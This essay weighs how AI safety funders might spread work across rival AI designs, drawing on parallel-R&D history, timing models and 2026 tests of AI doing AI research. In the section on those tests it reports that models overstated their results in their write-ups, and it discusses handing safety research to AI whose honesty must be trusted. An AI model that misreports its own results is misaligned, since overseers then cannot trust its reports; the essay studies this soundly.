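### If the chances are only guesses

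Past frequencies can't give the chance that route B will win, since the race happens only once. Muldoon and Weisberg raise this problem about models like Kitcher's. They argue that a research programme's assumptions are either sound or faulty, so a figure such as 25% can only describe what scientists would be willing to bet, and different scientists would bet differently. Kitcher defends exact figures as an idealisation of rougher judgements, such as that too few people are working on something. A funder makes such judgements anyway, and writing them down as numbers lets the funder see which ones matter.

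The next table changes one assumption at a time. The middle column shows how to divide the next ten units if nothing transfers, and the last shows the transfer rate above which the next unit should go to LLMs.

| Assumption | Next ten units (LLMs / B / C) | Transfer rate that favours LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0 / 6.3 / 3.7 | 18% |
| Chances of 50%, 30% and 20% | 0 / 5.4 / 4.6 | 28% |
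| Chances of 90%, 7% and 3% | 3.0 / 4.7 / 2.3 | 4% |
| Existing work of 80, 15 and 5 | 0 / 5.0 / 5.0 | 6% |
| Square-root returns | 3.8 / 5.1 / 1.0 | 4% |

If nothing transfers, the neglected routes get at least six of the next ten units in every row, even for a funder who gives LLMs a 90% chance. The 18% threshold is much less secure, and in three of the five rows a transfer rate of only 6% sends the next unit to LLMs.

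How much harm the imbalance does is even less certain. If no work transfers between routes and returns are logarithmic, dividing the field's work 96/3/1 instead of 70/20/10 does as much damage as losing 32% of the budget. Under square-root returns, the same 96/3/1 division is only about 1% worse than the best one. The next few units of work would then still do more good on the neglected routes, but the gain from moving them would be small. People who think the field badly neglects other routes are therefore assuming both that little LLM work would carry over and that the first work on a route achieves a great deal.

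### Researchers are not interchangeable

The model moves money between routes as if any researcher could work on any of them. In practice, scientists who change subject do less influential work. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found this penalty across fields, career stages and kinds of funding. The analysis covered more than 25 million papers over 45 years, and the impact of new work fell steeply the further researchers moved from their earlier work, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientists face 'pivot penalty' for changing research focus* (2025). Even scientists who switched to Covid-19 lost citations, despite the great interest in the subject. Citations are an imperfect measure here, since even good papers on neglected routes find few readers.

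How much the switching penalty matters depends on the transfer rate. With the original numbers and no transfer, a unit on B is worth about nine times as much as one on LLMs, so a researcher who moved to B would need only 11% of their former productivity to do as much good as before. At a transfer rate of 5% they would need 37%, and at 10% they would need 62%. The penalty is therefore a weak objection to funding routes very different from LLMs, unless it is extreme, and a stronger objection to funding routes where a fair amount of LLM work carries over. But researchers are also likely to lose the most productivity when they switch to very different routes.

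Persuading researchers to change topics is expensive too. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used data from the US National Institutes of Health and found that even a small change of topic required a substantial amount of money. But more productive scientists tended to pursue the targeted grants, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

A funder can support neglected routes without retraining LLM specialists. New doctoral students have little earlier expertise to lose, and some people already know a neglected route from building it. A reinforcement-learning researcher could study what goals an agent learns from reward alone without changing subject as much as an expert on attention heads would. Spreading grants over several specialised groups also means that no team has to divide its attention, a separate problem for organisations that pursue more than one design themselves.

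## What happened to organisations that backed several designs

Governments and companies have often paid for several designs at once because they couldn't tell which would work. Two famous government programmes succeeded this way. Companies have had more mixed results, and display makers that worked on two designs in-house were slow to master the one that won.

### Cheap trials before an expensive choice

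Trying a new design usually costs much less than finishing it. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, used this to model how many competing projects the US Air Force should run. The Air Force could start several, compare their early results, and pay for the expensive stage of only one. Nelson thought this made most sense when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, nobody knew which approach was best, and a prototype cost little compared with the whole system. DuPont developed nylon in a similar way. In 1934 its chemists made 81 related compounds and took only five into further experiments.

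In 1961 Nelson published a worked example, which Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, retells. A prototype fighter aircraft costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the design is a good one, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. A poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. With two prototypes, the chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.6² = 64%, so the expected cost in millions of dollars is

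(2 × 10) + (0.64 × 50) + (0.36 × 100) = 88.

With one prototype it is 90. The second prototype therefore more than pays for itself, and it also saves time.

| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |

If each month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, three prototypes are best.

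Scherer points out that Nelson left out the cheaper plan of testing one prototype and building another only if the first is poor. With up to three attempts, this costs $80.4 million on average but takes 65.7 months. On these numbers, it beats running prototypes side by side only if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars.

A programme can also combine the two plans by working in rounds. Scherer calculated how many experiments it would be most profitable to schedule if each had a 1% chance of success. In one case, the best number was 108 if they all had to run in the same year, which gave a 66% chance of at least one success. With two years available, the best number was 174, half in each year. This raised the chance of success to 83%, and there was a 58% chance that the first half would succeed and make the second unnecessary. Third and fourth rounds added little profit.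 A safety funder with time for two rounds of grants could likewise keep some money for the second.

Nelson's model suits a choice between safety methods for one route better than a choice between routes. A cheap trial may show that a method fails on world models, but it can't show whether world models will lead to advanced AI. The Air Force could decide which aircraft to fly, whereas a safety funder has to respond to whichever route developers take. The funder may therefore have to fund work on several routes long after the Air Force would have closed all projects but one. But the Air Force needed only one fighter, while several safety methods can protect the same AI system. Scherer notes that the case for parallel projects is stronger when a second success is still useful.

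### How much extra projects help

If two independent teams try to make the same kind of AI safe, and each has a 30% chance of success, there is a 51% chance that at least one succeeds, as in the earlier example of two safety methods.

Now suppose that every project relies on the same assumption, such as that a model's internal activity reveals its goals. The assumption has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each project has a 60% chance of working, and if it is false, they all fail. One project still has a 30% chance, but two have only

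0.5 × (1 − 0.4²) = 42%.

| Number of projects | Independent | Relying on the same assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 4 | 76% | 49% |

No number of projects can raise the last column above 50%. A funder who already supports one project that needs the assumption would do better to add one that doesn't, which gives 51%, than to add three more that do. Scherer warns that this problem can arise when one organisation runs all the trials and favours certain broad approaches.

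These figures give every success equal weight. In the samples of innovations that Scherer cites, the most profitable tenth earned between 48% and 93% of the profits. If the value of safety research is similarly concentrated in a few projects, it is worth running more small projects, because each is another chance at a rare big success.

Parallel projects save money only if somebody closes the weaker ones. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that closing a project gets harder when exploring an idea changes the list of things to try. An aircraft that can't reach the required speed has clearly failed, but a team whose interpretability tool fails on one model can propose a different model, a new version of the tool or another use for it. Each proposal may be reasonable, but a funder who keeps agreeing makes a long-term commitment without deciding to.

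### Rival ways to make an atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb in the Second World War, needed either plutonium, which reactors can make, or uranium-235, which is hard to separate from the much more common uranium-238. According to Scherer, the US authorities first supported five approaches, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million, and took four into production.

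Many scientists at first thought the centrifuge was the best hope for separating uranium. It spins uranium gas so that the heavier kind collects at the edge. The Department of Energy's *Centrifuges* reports that an experimental machine separated only 60% as much as theory predicted, so even a small plant might have needed 25,000 machines instead of 6,000. A full-scale model vibrated badly, and its motors and bearings kept failing.

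In November 1942 the project's leaders went straight to building full-scale plants for two other methods, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation. Gaseous diffusion pushes uranium gas through fine barriers, which the lighter kind of uranium passes through slightly faster. Electromagnetic separation uses magnets to bend the paths of charged uranium atoms by different amounts. Centrifuge research got limited support for another 14 months, until General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, decided not to extend it.

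Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, lists what the government had spent by the end of 1945.

| Method | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | $512 million | Enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb |
| Electromagnetic separation | $478 million | Enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb |
| Thermal diffusion | $16 million | Supplied slightly enriched uranium to the other plants |
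| Plutonium reactors at Hanford | $390 million | Made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb |
| Heavy water, a back-up for the reactors | $27 million | Little used, because the reactors worked with graphite |

Together these cost $1.42 billion, three-quarters of the whole project. The three largest each cost about four or five times the original estimate, so they were no longer the cheap trials Nelson had in mind. The project's leaders paid for several full-scale plants because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. A business seeking a profit would have given up on separating uranium, according to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*. A safety funder who expects a catastrophe if the work fails also has reason to pay for back-ups that a company would reject.

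Predictions about the methods were poor. Scherer writes that their ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943. At the end of 1941 the two favourites were gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge, and of these only gaseous diffusion worked. The project had started the separation methods as rivals, but they turned out to be useful as successive stages. The centrifuge had only been tried too early, since poorer countries later preferred it to the methods that had beaten it. A team that gives up on a route after a few bad years may similarly be right that it won't work in the next few years but wrong to rule it out for the next thirty.

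### Vaccines on several platforms

Operation Warp Speed was the US government's programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, launched in May 2020. gutsandgrowth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy* quotes its leaders as planning a portfolio of eight vaccines, two on each of four platforms, or general techniques for making vaccines. An mRNA vaccine, for example, gives the body's cells instructions for making a viral protein, while a protein vaccine contains the protein itself. Using several platforms protected the programme if a whole technique failed, and the second vaccine on each platform protected it if one company's product failed.

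Relias Media's *COVID-19 Vaccine Update* lists five of the programme's vaccines in final-stage trials, on three platforms. US regulators authorised the two mRNA vaccines, Pfizer-BioNTech's and Moderna's, in December 2020. They authorised Janssen's, which uses a modified virus to deliver genetic instructions, in February 2021, and Novavax's protein vaccine in July 2022. AstraZeneca's never received US authorisation, although many other countries used it. According to BioCentury, sceptics had pointed out that no vaccine against a new pathogen had ever been developed in less than four years.

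By late 2021 the programme had spent more than $30 billion on developing, making and buying vaccines, according to a Reuters story on the news site Rappler. Most of the speed came from running steps at the same time. Some trial phases overlapped with one another and with animal studies, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The legal site LexBlog reports that the GAO also praised the programme for investing in several vaccines before the full results were in, because this sped up production and distribution.

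Backing several vaccines helped less with manufacturing. Moncef Slaoui, one of the leaders of Operation Warp Speed, had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, which was about ten times too many. It is also unclear how much this approach contributed to the programme's success, because one of the first two vaccines, Pfizer's, would probably have existed anyway. Pfizer had taken a large advance order from the US government but no US money for development.

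Safety funders can copy Warp Speed's structure more easily than its method of choosing winners. The programme paid separate companies, most of which worked on a single vaccine and so didn't have to divide their attention between platforms. Each vaccine then went through a trial with tens of thousands of volunteers, which showed how well it worked. No trial can yet show that a safety method will work on an AI more capable than any that exists, so a funder could back eight methods and still not know which ones had worked.

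Both programmes are also famous because they succeeded. An estimate of how often parallel projects are worth the money would have to include programmes that tried several approaches and got nothing from any of them.

### Plasma and liquid crystal displays

Studies of whole industries include more of the failures. Makers of flat-panel displays spent decades choosing between plasma and liquid crystal, which eventually won. In plasma displays, small cells of gas produce the light, while liquid crystal controls how much light gets through from behind.

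In *Falling Flat*, Eggers (2012) followed the flat-panel display industry from 1964 to 2003. Companies that had started with plasma later built less knowledge of liquid crystal. Eggers argues that failure made them cautious, so they chose less risky projects. Companies that worked on both designs were also slow to build knowledge of liquid crystal, which Eggers attributes to weaker incentives and problems with coordination. Companies that waited until the winner was clear were also at a disadvantage, because they had missed years of learning. Companies with useful related assets, such as component suppliers or products that needed displays, did better but didn't fully overcome the problem.

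Kim, Kim and Chen (2020), in *Keeping Options Alive*, looked at 330,774 patents from 1,166 display companies between 1970 and 2010. They counted a company as backing both designs if neither made up more than 80% of its display patents in its first five years. Across all companies, backing both brought no clear advantage. But among those that entered from 1983 onwards, the estimates imply that companies backing both filed

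- about 72% more liquid crystal patents than companies that started with plasma
- about 36% more plasma patents than companies that started with liquid crystal.

They also did about as well on each design as the companies that specialised in it. The absolute differences were small, at 0.61 liquid crystal patents and 0.08 plasma patents a year, partly because companies filed no patents in more than half of the years studied.

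The result was better partly because plasma made a comeback. Liquid crystal looked like the winner in the 1980s, but it was hard to make in large sizes, and in the mid-2000s plasma had over 70% of the market for flat televisions larger than 40 inches. Kim and colleagues add that early entrants faced many competing technologies, so backing two still left them exposed if one of the others won. By the time the late entrants arrived, two designs covered nearly every plausible outcome. A safety funder facing nine possible routes to advanced AI is closer to the early entrants' position, and backing one other route alongside LLMs would leave most of the uncertainty in place.

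A company's structure may also matter. Kim and colleagues expected large business groups to handle two designs better, because each subsidiary could specialise in one and answer for its own results. Late entrants that backed both designs filed more liquid crystal patents if they had many subsidiaries, but the evidence was weak, and there was no such effect for plasma patents.

### When a wrong start helped

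Eggers found in *Competing technologies and industry evolution* (2014) that the companies that made the most valuable liquid crystal products had started with plasma and switched. Eggers writes in *Get Ahead by Betting Wrong* that the evidence covers 55 companies and 694 products, and names IBM among the companies that started with plasma and became leaders in liquid crystal.

Eggers offers two explanations. Companies that backed liquid crystal from the beginning had invested heavily in early versions that didn't become the standard and were reluctant to abandon them. The plasma companies had no such investments to protect. They also knew more than late entrants, probably because they had learned what customers wanted from a display, which was useful whichever design won.

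Both explanations have counterparts in AI safety. Someone who builds interpretability tools for today's transformers could be right that LLMs will win and still end up with tools built for an outdated version of them. Someone who learns how to catch an AI cheating on a test keeps most of that skill when the architecture changes.

This result is compatible with Eggers's earlier finding that plasma companies were slow to learn about liquid crystal, because the earlier study measured knowledge and the later one measured the value of products. The later study also leaves out companies that never got out of plasma, since they have no liquid crystal products to measure. Suppose ten companies start with each design, the two groups are equally varied, and only the three best plasma companies manage to switch. The study would then compare the best three of one group with all ten of the other. The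 three that switched could have more valuable products on average even if starting with plasma had harmed every one of them. Eggers calls the result an "existence proof" that companies can succeed after a wrong start, which is a more modest claim than saying a wrong start helps them.

Eggers (2015), in *Reversing course*, used interviews and internal documents to explain how IBM recovered after leading the plasma display market. IBM combined central and divisional research, which gave it some of the advantages of both. Its middle managers also persuaded senior managers to think about business needs instead of technical details, which helped avoid the bias that a failure often leaves behind. A safety team whose method had failed on one kind of AI might likewise get a fairer hearing for its next proposal by starting with the harm it wants to prevent.

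### Switching in personal computers and disk drives

Early makers of personal computers could choose among processors from many suppliers, until Intel's x86 design became the standard. Tegarden, Hatfield and Echols (1999), in *Doomed from the start*, found that companies that began with another design and later switched to x86 were more likely to survive and had larger market shares, even if they had entered the industry late.

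In *The Role of Pre-Entry Experience, Entry Timing, and Product Technology Strategies*, Bayus and Agarwal (2007) studied 623 personal-computer makers from 1974 to 1994, 78% of which left the industry. Only about a third of the makers that entered before 1985 started with x86. Among the rest, 59% of companies that came from other industries later switched to it, but only 34% of start-ups did.

Their estimates imply that companies that ever offered x86 left the industry at a rate about 82% lower than those that never did. This probably exaggerates the benefit of switching, because companies that survived longer had more time to switch. Comparing companies by the processor they started with avoids this problem. Among start-ups that entered before 1985, those that started with x86 left at a rate about 64% lower than the rest. For companies from other industries, the difference was about 36% and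 could have been due to chance. These companies probably had more money and experience to help them recover from a wrong choice. Apple was an exception among the start-ups, surviving without offering x86 in those years.

Computer makers had years to switch processor designs. IBM chose an x86 processor for its first personal computer in 1981, and x86 did not pass half of the market until 1988. If a new AI route went from its first clear success to dangerous systems in a year or two, safety researchers would have much less time to switch.

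*Strategies for Survival in Fast-Changing Industries* (Christensen, Suarez and Utterback, 1996) counts 17 disk-drive makers in 1976 and another 124 that entered later, of which only 24 were still in the industry at the end of the period studied. Companies that adopted the key elements of the dominant design were more than twice as likely to survive as those that ignored it. The elements that mattered changed how the parts of a drive worked together. Adopting the new standard motors made no significant difference.

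The best time to enter was from 1980 to 1983, just before the dominant design emerged. An otherwise badly placed company had an estimated 67% chance of failing in its fifth year if it had entered in those years, and an 85% chance if it had entered at another time. Christensen and colleagues suggest that earlier entrants had learned skills that the new design made less useful, which is another reason to avoid very detailed safety work on an early prototype.

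Most of this evidence is about companies that switched from one design to another. Only the display studies compare companies that backed two designs with companies that specialised. A successful switch shows that a company can survive a wrong first choice, but not that it should have worked on both designs from the start.

### Hedging across a field

Disk-drive customers lost little when most of the industry's companies disappeared, because they needed only one company to get the design right. The main features of the winning design came from four companies, and a fifth, Maxtor, was the first to combine them in one drive. Similarly, an AI safety team can fail without much harm if another team has solved the problem for the route that wins. But if nobody has worked on that route, a new entrant may not have time to solve it.

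An invented example shows how this changes the value of a hedge. Suppose one route has a 70% chance of winning and another has 30%. A group with 10 units of money makes 10 units of safety progress if it works on one route, but only 4 on each if it works on both, because coordination uses up the rest. Two separate groups with 5 units of money each, working on different routes, make 5 units of progress each.

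| Arrangement | Average progress on the winning route | Progress if the less likely route wins |
|---|---|---|
| One group on the likelier route | 7 | 0 |
| One group on both routes | 4 | 4 |
| Two separate groups | 5 | 5 |

A company that wants the highest average should specialise. But suppose that 3 units of progress are enough to prevent a catastrophe. The specialised group then prevents it 70% of the time, while either hedge prevents it every time. Separate groups do better than a divided one in both columns, so the slow progress of display makers that backed both designs is a weak argument against funding different teams to work on different routes. The advantage of hedging depends on how much progress is needed, though. If preventing a catastrophe took 6 units, both hedges would fail on either route, and putting everything into the likelier one would be the only plan that could succeed.

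## Starting early, waiting, or leaving the work to AI

Safety teams working on different routes don't all have to start at the same time. Research done today on one design may be wasted if that design never matters, or if its early version looks little like the one that leads to advanced AI. Waiting until the successful design is clear avoids that waste, but may leave too little time for the research.

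### How the value of safety work changes with time

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord called the first problem with early work nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years on one approach may find that the danger lay elsewhere, or that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought that specific research could quite plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later. The transformer replaced recurrent networks a few years after the article, so a detailed safety study of those networks would soon have lost much of its value.

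Other kinds of work are worth more when done early. An hour spent building up a field might lead to a hundred hours of work by other people later. Money, training and influence also keep their value better than specific research, because people can direct them at whatever turns out to matter. Finally, some research has to happen in stages, with each stage depending on the one before. Ord was least sure about this last reason, since the examples from business covered a couple of years at most.

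Suppose a route has a 20% chance of winning, so a grant for safety work on it today has a 20% chance of being useful. A funder who keeps the money until the winner is clear can fund the right route, but the work helps only if it finishes in time. Waiting is therefore better if the chance of finishing in time is above 20%. If the work takes three years and the time left once the winner is clear is equally likely to be anything from zero to five years, that chance is 40%, and the funder should wait. If at most two years will be left, the chance is zero, and the funder should start now.

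This leaves out what other funders do. Once a winner is clear, many of them will pay for work on it, so each late grant will add less. Cotton-Barratt (2015) similarly argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that only people working now can prepare for a danger that comes soon, while many more will have time to prepare for one that comes later.

Cotton-Barratt compared AI that arrives within 20 years with AI that arrives in the 50 years after that. With logarithmic returns, the value of extra work on the early case relative to the late one is the product of three ratios. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates, and the median answers were that

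- early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI
- work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early case
- the late case would receive 10 times as much work in total.

This gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work on the early case was about three times as valuable, even though that case was much less likely.

A second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that a 1% increase today is still a 1% increase decades later. The comparison then depends on how much work each case has received so far, not on the total it will eventually receive. The median estimate was that the late case had received three times as much as the early case, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and makes work on the late case about 1.5 times as valuable. The answers varied so widely that, in the first model, combining the lowest estimates of each ratio would give 0.12 and combining the highest would give 153.

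The first model's reasoning also applies to rival designs. If one became dominant in 2028, people would have only the safety research done by then to rely on, whereas a design that became dominant in 2045 could have had two decades of research. An early shift therefore deserves more preparation than its probability alone suggests.

Ord's more recent view, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), partly supports the opposite conclusion. Ord gives a median date of 2038 for AI powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. There is only about a one in five chance that it arrives within five years, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80% of its value. Ord wants governments and academics to do more to prepare for an early arrival, but thinks people already working on AI risk probably undervalue projects that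 take five years or more. One of Ord's examples is founding a research field, and the safety of a neglected route would be such a field.

Gan's model of how an AI company should divide its computing power supports early spending for another reason. Safety knowledge reduces the danger at every later moment, so knowledge gained early protects for longer. But the model covers one company over about 18 months, and knowledge in it never goes out of date. Over ten months, for example, knowledge gained at the start would give ten months of protection. If a new design took over after five months and only a tenth of the knowledge carried over, the protection would be worth 5 + (0.1 × 5) = 5.5 months. Gan's result is a good reason to spend early on work that carries over, but it doesn't help a funder choose between routes.

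### How much warning a new design would give

Whether a funder can wait depends on the lead time, which starts at the first clear sign that a new route will win. For example, a safety programme might have stages that must be done in sequence and take three years in total.

If the new design needed five years of scaling, a funder could wait for the sign, start the three-year programme and finish with two years to spare. World models may scale this slowly, because their developers need a lot of first-person video that nobody has collected yet. But if large laboratories could scale the design up within nine months, the first two and a quarter years of the programme would have to be complete before the sign appeared. Extra money at that point could make each stage bigger but couldn't shorten the sequence much.

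Scott Alexander expects a short lead time because the computing power already exists. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* says that any leading company willing to bet on a new design in 2030 could quickly give it enough computing power to train models the size of a human brain. This argument applies to designs that need only more of the same chips, so a design that needed new data, new robots or a different kind of chip could still take years.

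Steven Byrnes expects even less warning from brain-like AI, which he thinks would hardly need scaling. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he estimates that it would go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in two years or less. A single training run, lasting perhaps a couple of weeks, might be enough to make that jump.

He argues that an LLM gets impressive abilities early by copying people, while a brain-like AI would have to work its way up to human understanding from scratch, as AlphaZero did in Go. It would do nothing impressive until its developers had solved nearly every hard problem in its design. Anything that could stop it from becoming superintelligent would probably have stopped it before that point. By the time outsiders noticed it, its developers would have almost no work left, so safety research would already have to be ready.

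AlphaZero may be a poor guide to the speed of this last step, because it could play millions of games against itself in a short time. An AI that learned from laboratory experiments or from dealing with people would have to wait for the results. One reader who replied to the essay expects computing power to remain a main driver of progress in any paradigm, and thinks the transition would take between six months and a few years, possibly a decade.

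Byrnes's research is an example of starting early. He expects the developers of brain-like AI to have a place in their code for a reward function but not know what to put there. At first they can use trial and error, switching the AI off when it misbehaves, but this becomes dangerous once the AI is capable enough. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2025) says he wants them to find a literature "full of clear explanations and viable ideas" when they start looking for a better answer.

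The work has also been sequential. Byrnes spent years on a theory of how the brain might produce drives such as compassion, and published a sketch of it at the end of 2024. He spent 2025 applying it to alignment, and left for 2026 the question of what an AI with something like human social instincts would do. A hundred people hired at the last moment couldn't have done these steps at the same time. But an early start doesn't guarantee an answer. Byrnes has two general plans, shaping the AI's desires directly or building something like human social instincts into its reward function, and he thinks both have severe problems. One worry about the second is that such instincts may work well only in a being that runs at human speed and lives among others of roughly equal power.

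### Cheap ways to stay ready

The early stages of research are often slow but cheap, while the later ones need many people. Suppose that three researchers need two years to work out what the safety problems of a new design are, and that 60 people then need six months to develop and test solutions. The first stage takes 6 person-years and the second takes 30. Doing both now would cost 36 person-years. If the route has a 20% chance of winning, doing only the first stage now and the second if the route wins costs on average

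6 + (0.2 × 30) = 12 person-years.

The main benefit of a small standing team is that it reduces the lead time needed from two and a half years to six months. It also gives newcomers somebody to learn from, which matters more if many arrive at once.

Monitoring buys earlier warning. One or two analysts could watch whether small versions of a new design improve faster with computing power than LLMs do, whether respected researchers are moving to it, and whether a large company has begun a big training run. Most alarms would be false, though. If 5% of promising designs eventually win, and a warning sign appears for 90% of the winners and 10% of the others, the chance that a design with the sign will win is

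(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%.

That justifies enlarging a standing team, but not moving the whole budget. Monitoring would help least if a company kept its design secret, or if Byrnes is right that brain-like AI will look unimpressive until almost the end of its development.

With a test suite that runs on any system, researchers could test a new design on the day they got access to it, instead of spending months rebuilding their tests. The suite would need simulated environments as well as text, so that it could test a robot's world model. Running it now on hybrids, Mamba and small world models would show where it breaks and help measure the transfer rate, which affects the budget more than any other number in the earlier model. Researchers still wouldn't know what a good score means for a system that learns in an unfamiliar way.

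### Leaving the work to aligned language models

A stronger argument against hedging is that LLMs may do the safety research on their successors. If they became as good at research as the best people, and people could trust them, they might do years of work in a few months, and it would be clear by then which design needed the work. In that case, human work on rival designs would have been mostly unnecessary, and the best use of money today would be to make LLMs trustworthy.

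In the budget model, which uses invented numbers, a unit of work on route B was worth about nine times as much as one on LLMs when nothing transferred between routes. If there were a 50% chance that AI would do the work on B in time anyway, a unit of work on B would still be worth more than four times as much. But if the transfer rate were 10%, the same chance would make work on LLMs slightly more valuable. The possibility of AI doing later safety research would also make LLM safety work more valuable in itself, because the research on every later design would depend on it.

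The safety researchers John Wentworth and Ryan Greenblatt disagreed about this in an online discussion. Wentworth thinks that nearly every field has a hard central problem, and that work on smaller problems probably won't carry over to the paradigm that solves it. Greenblatt replied that many fields, including medicine and computer chess, advance mostly through small improvements that combine easily. Even a design such as Mamba can reuse many parts of earlier ones. Wentworth answered that where small improvements add up, somebody has already solved the central problem. If so, it matters whether anyone has solved the central problem of AI safety, and Greenblatt pointed out that people in a field often can't tell whether theirs has been solved.

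Wentworth considers it "extremely obvious" that a paradigm shift will make large amounts of safety work obsolete before superintelligence arrives. Greenblatt doubts that the shift must come before people hand over all technical and strategic work to AI systems that are better than humans at every intellectual task. Those systems could then deal with the new paradigm themselves.

Wentworth expects handing the research over to AI to go wrong. He thinks early AI systems that do research will produce "slop", work that looks fine on a quick review but isn't. A person who understands only today's paradigm couldn't tell whether a proposed safety method would still work in the next one. So people would have to do much of the thinking about later paradigms before they could rely on AI for the rest.

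Greenblatt thinks people could hand safety research over to an AI without checking each piece, once they had assessed its judgement and honesty on other work and were satisfied. Wentworth replied that the AI would also have to keep its more powerful successors aligned, and that anyone who had built an AI they could trust to do this would already have solved the core of the problem.

Greenblatt thinks that careful use of current strategies might reduce the risk from handing over to superintelligence to about 25%, and he could imagine a considerably lower figure. With a risk of about 25%, human research on later designs would still be useful if it helped people recognise bad research by AI.

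Byrnes doubts that LLMs or brain-like AI will do the work. He expects LLMs to remain useful tools, like programming software, rather than become independent researchers. He thinks a brain-like AI good enough to help with alignment would arrive too late, because by then its developers would find it much easier to build superintelligence than to solve alignment.

### How well AI did AI research in 2026

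Results from 2026 support parts of both Wentworth's and Greenblatt's positions. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite experiments that cost thousands of dollars. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, which is the kind of failure Wentworth predicts. Two newer models, which already knew about the human method, did better but didn't fully solve the task. The test used only one invention, so the percentages might be quite different for others.

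In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published a study of AI agents working on two open-ended questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering and wrote two papers, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes the study as part of CRUX, a Princeton project whose members recorded their predictions before the runs. Two papers are a small sample, and people who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. Even so, programming ability evidently wasn't what limited the agents.

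A test's set-up can also make a model seem less capable than it is. MINT Research reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of ARC puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the testers let the model keep its private reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it.

Newer models have improved, but not enough to replace human researchers. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, gave 13 models 45 tasks from AI research, such as choosing training data and designing architectures. Each task started with a working solution, and a model's score was how much of the gap between that solution and a perfect result it closed. For example, a model that raised the share of problems solved from 11% to 74% would close 63 of the 89 remaining points and score 71%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average, 29.7%, and Claude Fable 5.2 was second with 27.4%. On pretraining tasks, no model averaged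 more than 6.2%. Some of these gaps may be impossible to close, since nobody can predict text perfectly, so the low scores don't necessarily mean that people would do much better.

In mathematics, AI did far better. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October, including a version that the proof-checking program Lean can verify. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. In November, people used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Experts had failed to solve these problems for decades, so difficulty alone can't explain the models' poor results in AI research. A likely reason is that each step of a proof is either valid or not, whereas open-ended research also requires judging whether the question,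 the experiment and the interpretation make sense.

People can measure success in some safety research, but not yet in all of it. Claude Opus 4.8 outperformed experienced human researchers at reducing faults that public tests already measured. AI should similarly be able to do much of the work of adapting a probe to a new architecture, because people can measure how often the probe is right. No test yet shows whether a reward function would give a superhuman agent good goals. Even a correctly proved theorem about such an agent could rest on assumptions that don't fit the real system. A funder can therefore expect AI to help with adapting tools sooner than with deciding what would make a new design safe, and should give human researchers an early start on deciding that.

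The overstated write-ups are a particular problem for a handover. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord noted that models have become better at avoiding mistakes that people can detect, so their answers may be getting vaguer and harder to disprove rather than more accurate. But Greenblatt has in mind AI far better than any of the models in these studies. These models' failures show that a handover would be premature now, but they are weak evidence about whether one will be possible before the next paradigm.

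### AI could also bring the next design sooner

AI good enough to do safety research on a new design may also be good enough to invent one. AI already does some of this work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model from a fairly vague instruction, and Anthropic says that Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, as The Decoder reports. Anthropic says people still make a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction.

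Ord told Wiblin that the effect on AI progress depends largely on whether that progress comes from many small improvements or from rare creative ideas, which models haven't yet shown they can produce. Byrnes thinks a new paradigm needs such an idea, and in 2025 he compared the search for it to the Riemann hypothesis, which no one had proved despite a million-dollar prize. People have since proved the hypothesis with AI's help, which suggests that AI could help find the missing idea too.

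Faster research would shorten the lead time, but it would harm safety only if safety research sped up less. Suppose the lead time would be 24 months without AI's help, 18 for research and 6 for training, and that safety work on the new design also needs 24 months. If AI makes the developers' research four times as fast, the lead time falls to

18/4 + 6 = 10.5 months.

If AI makes safety research only 1.5 times as fast, because safety results are harder to check, the safety work takes 16 months and finishes five and a half months too late. If AI instead makes it four times as fast, the work takes 6 months and finishes four and a half months early.

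## How safety funders choose, and whether they should steer development

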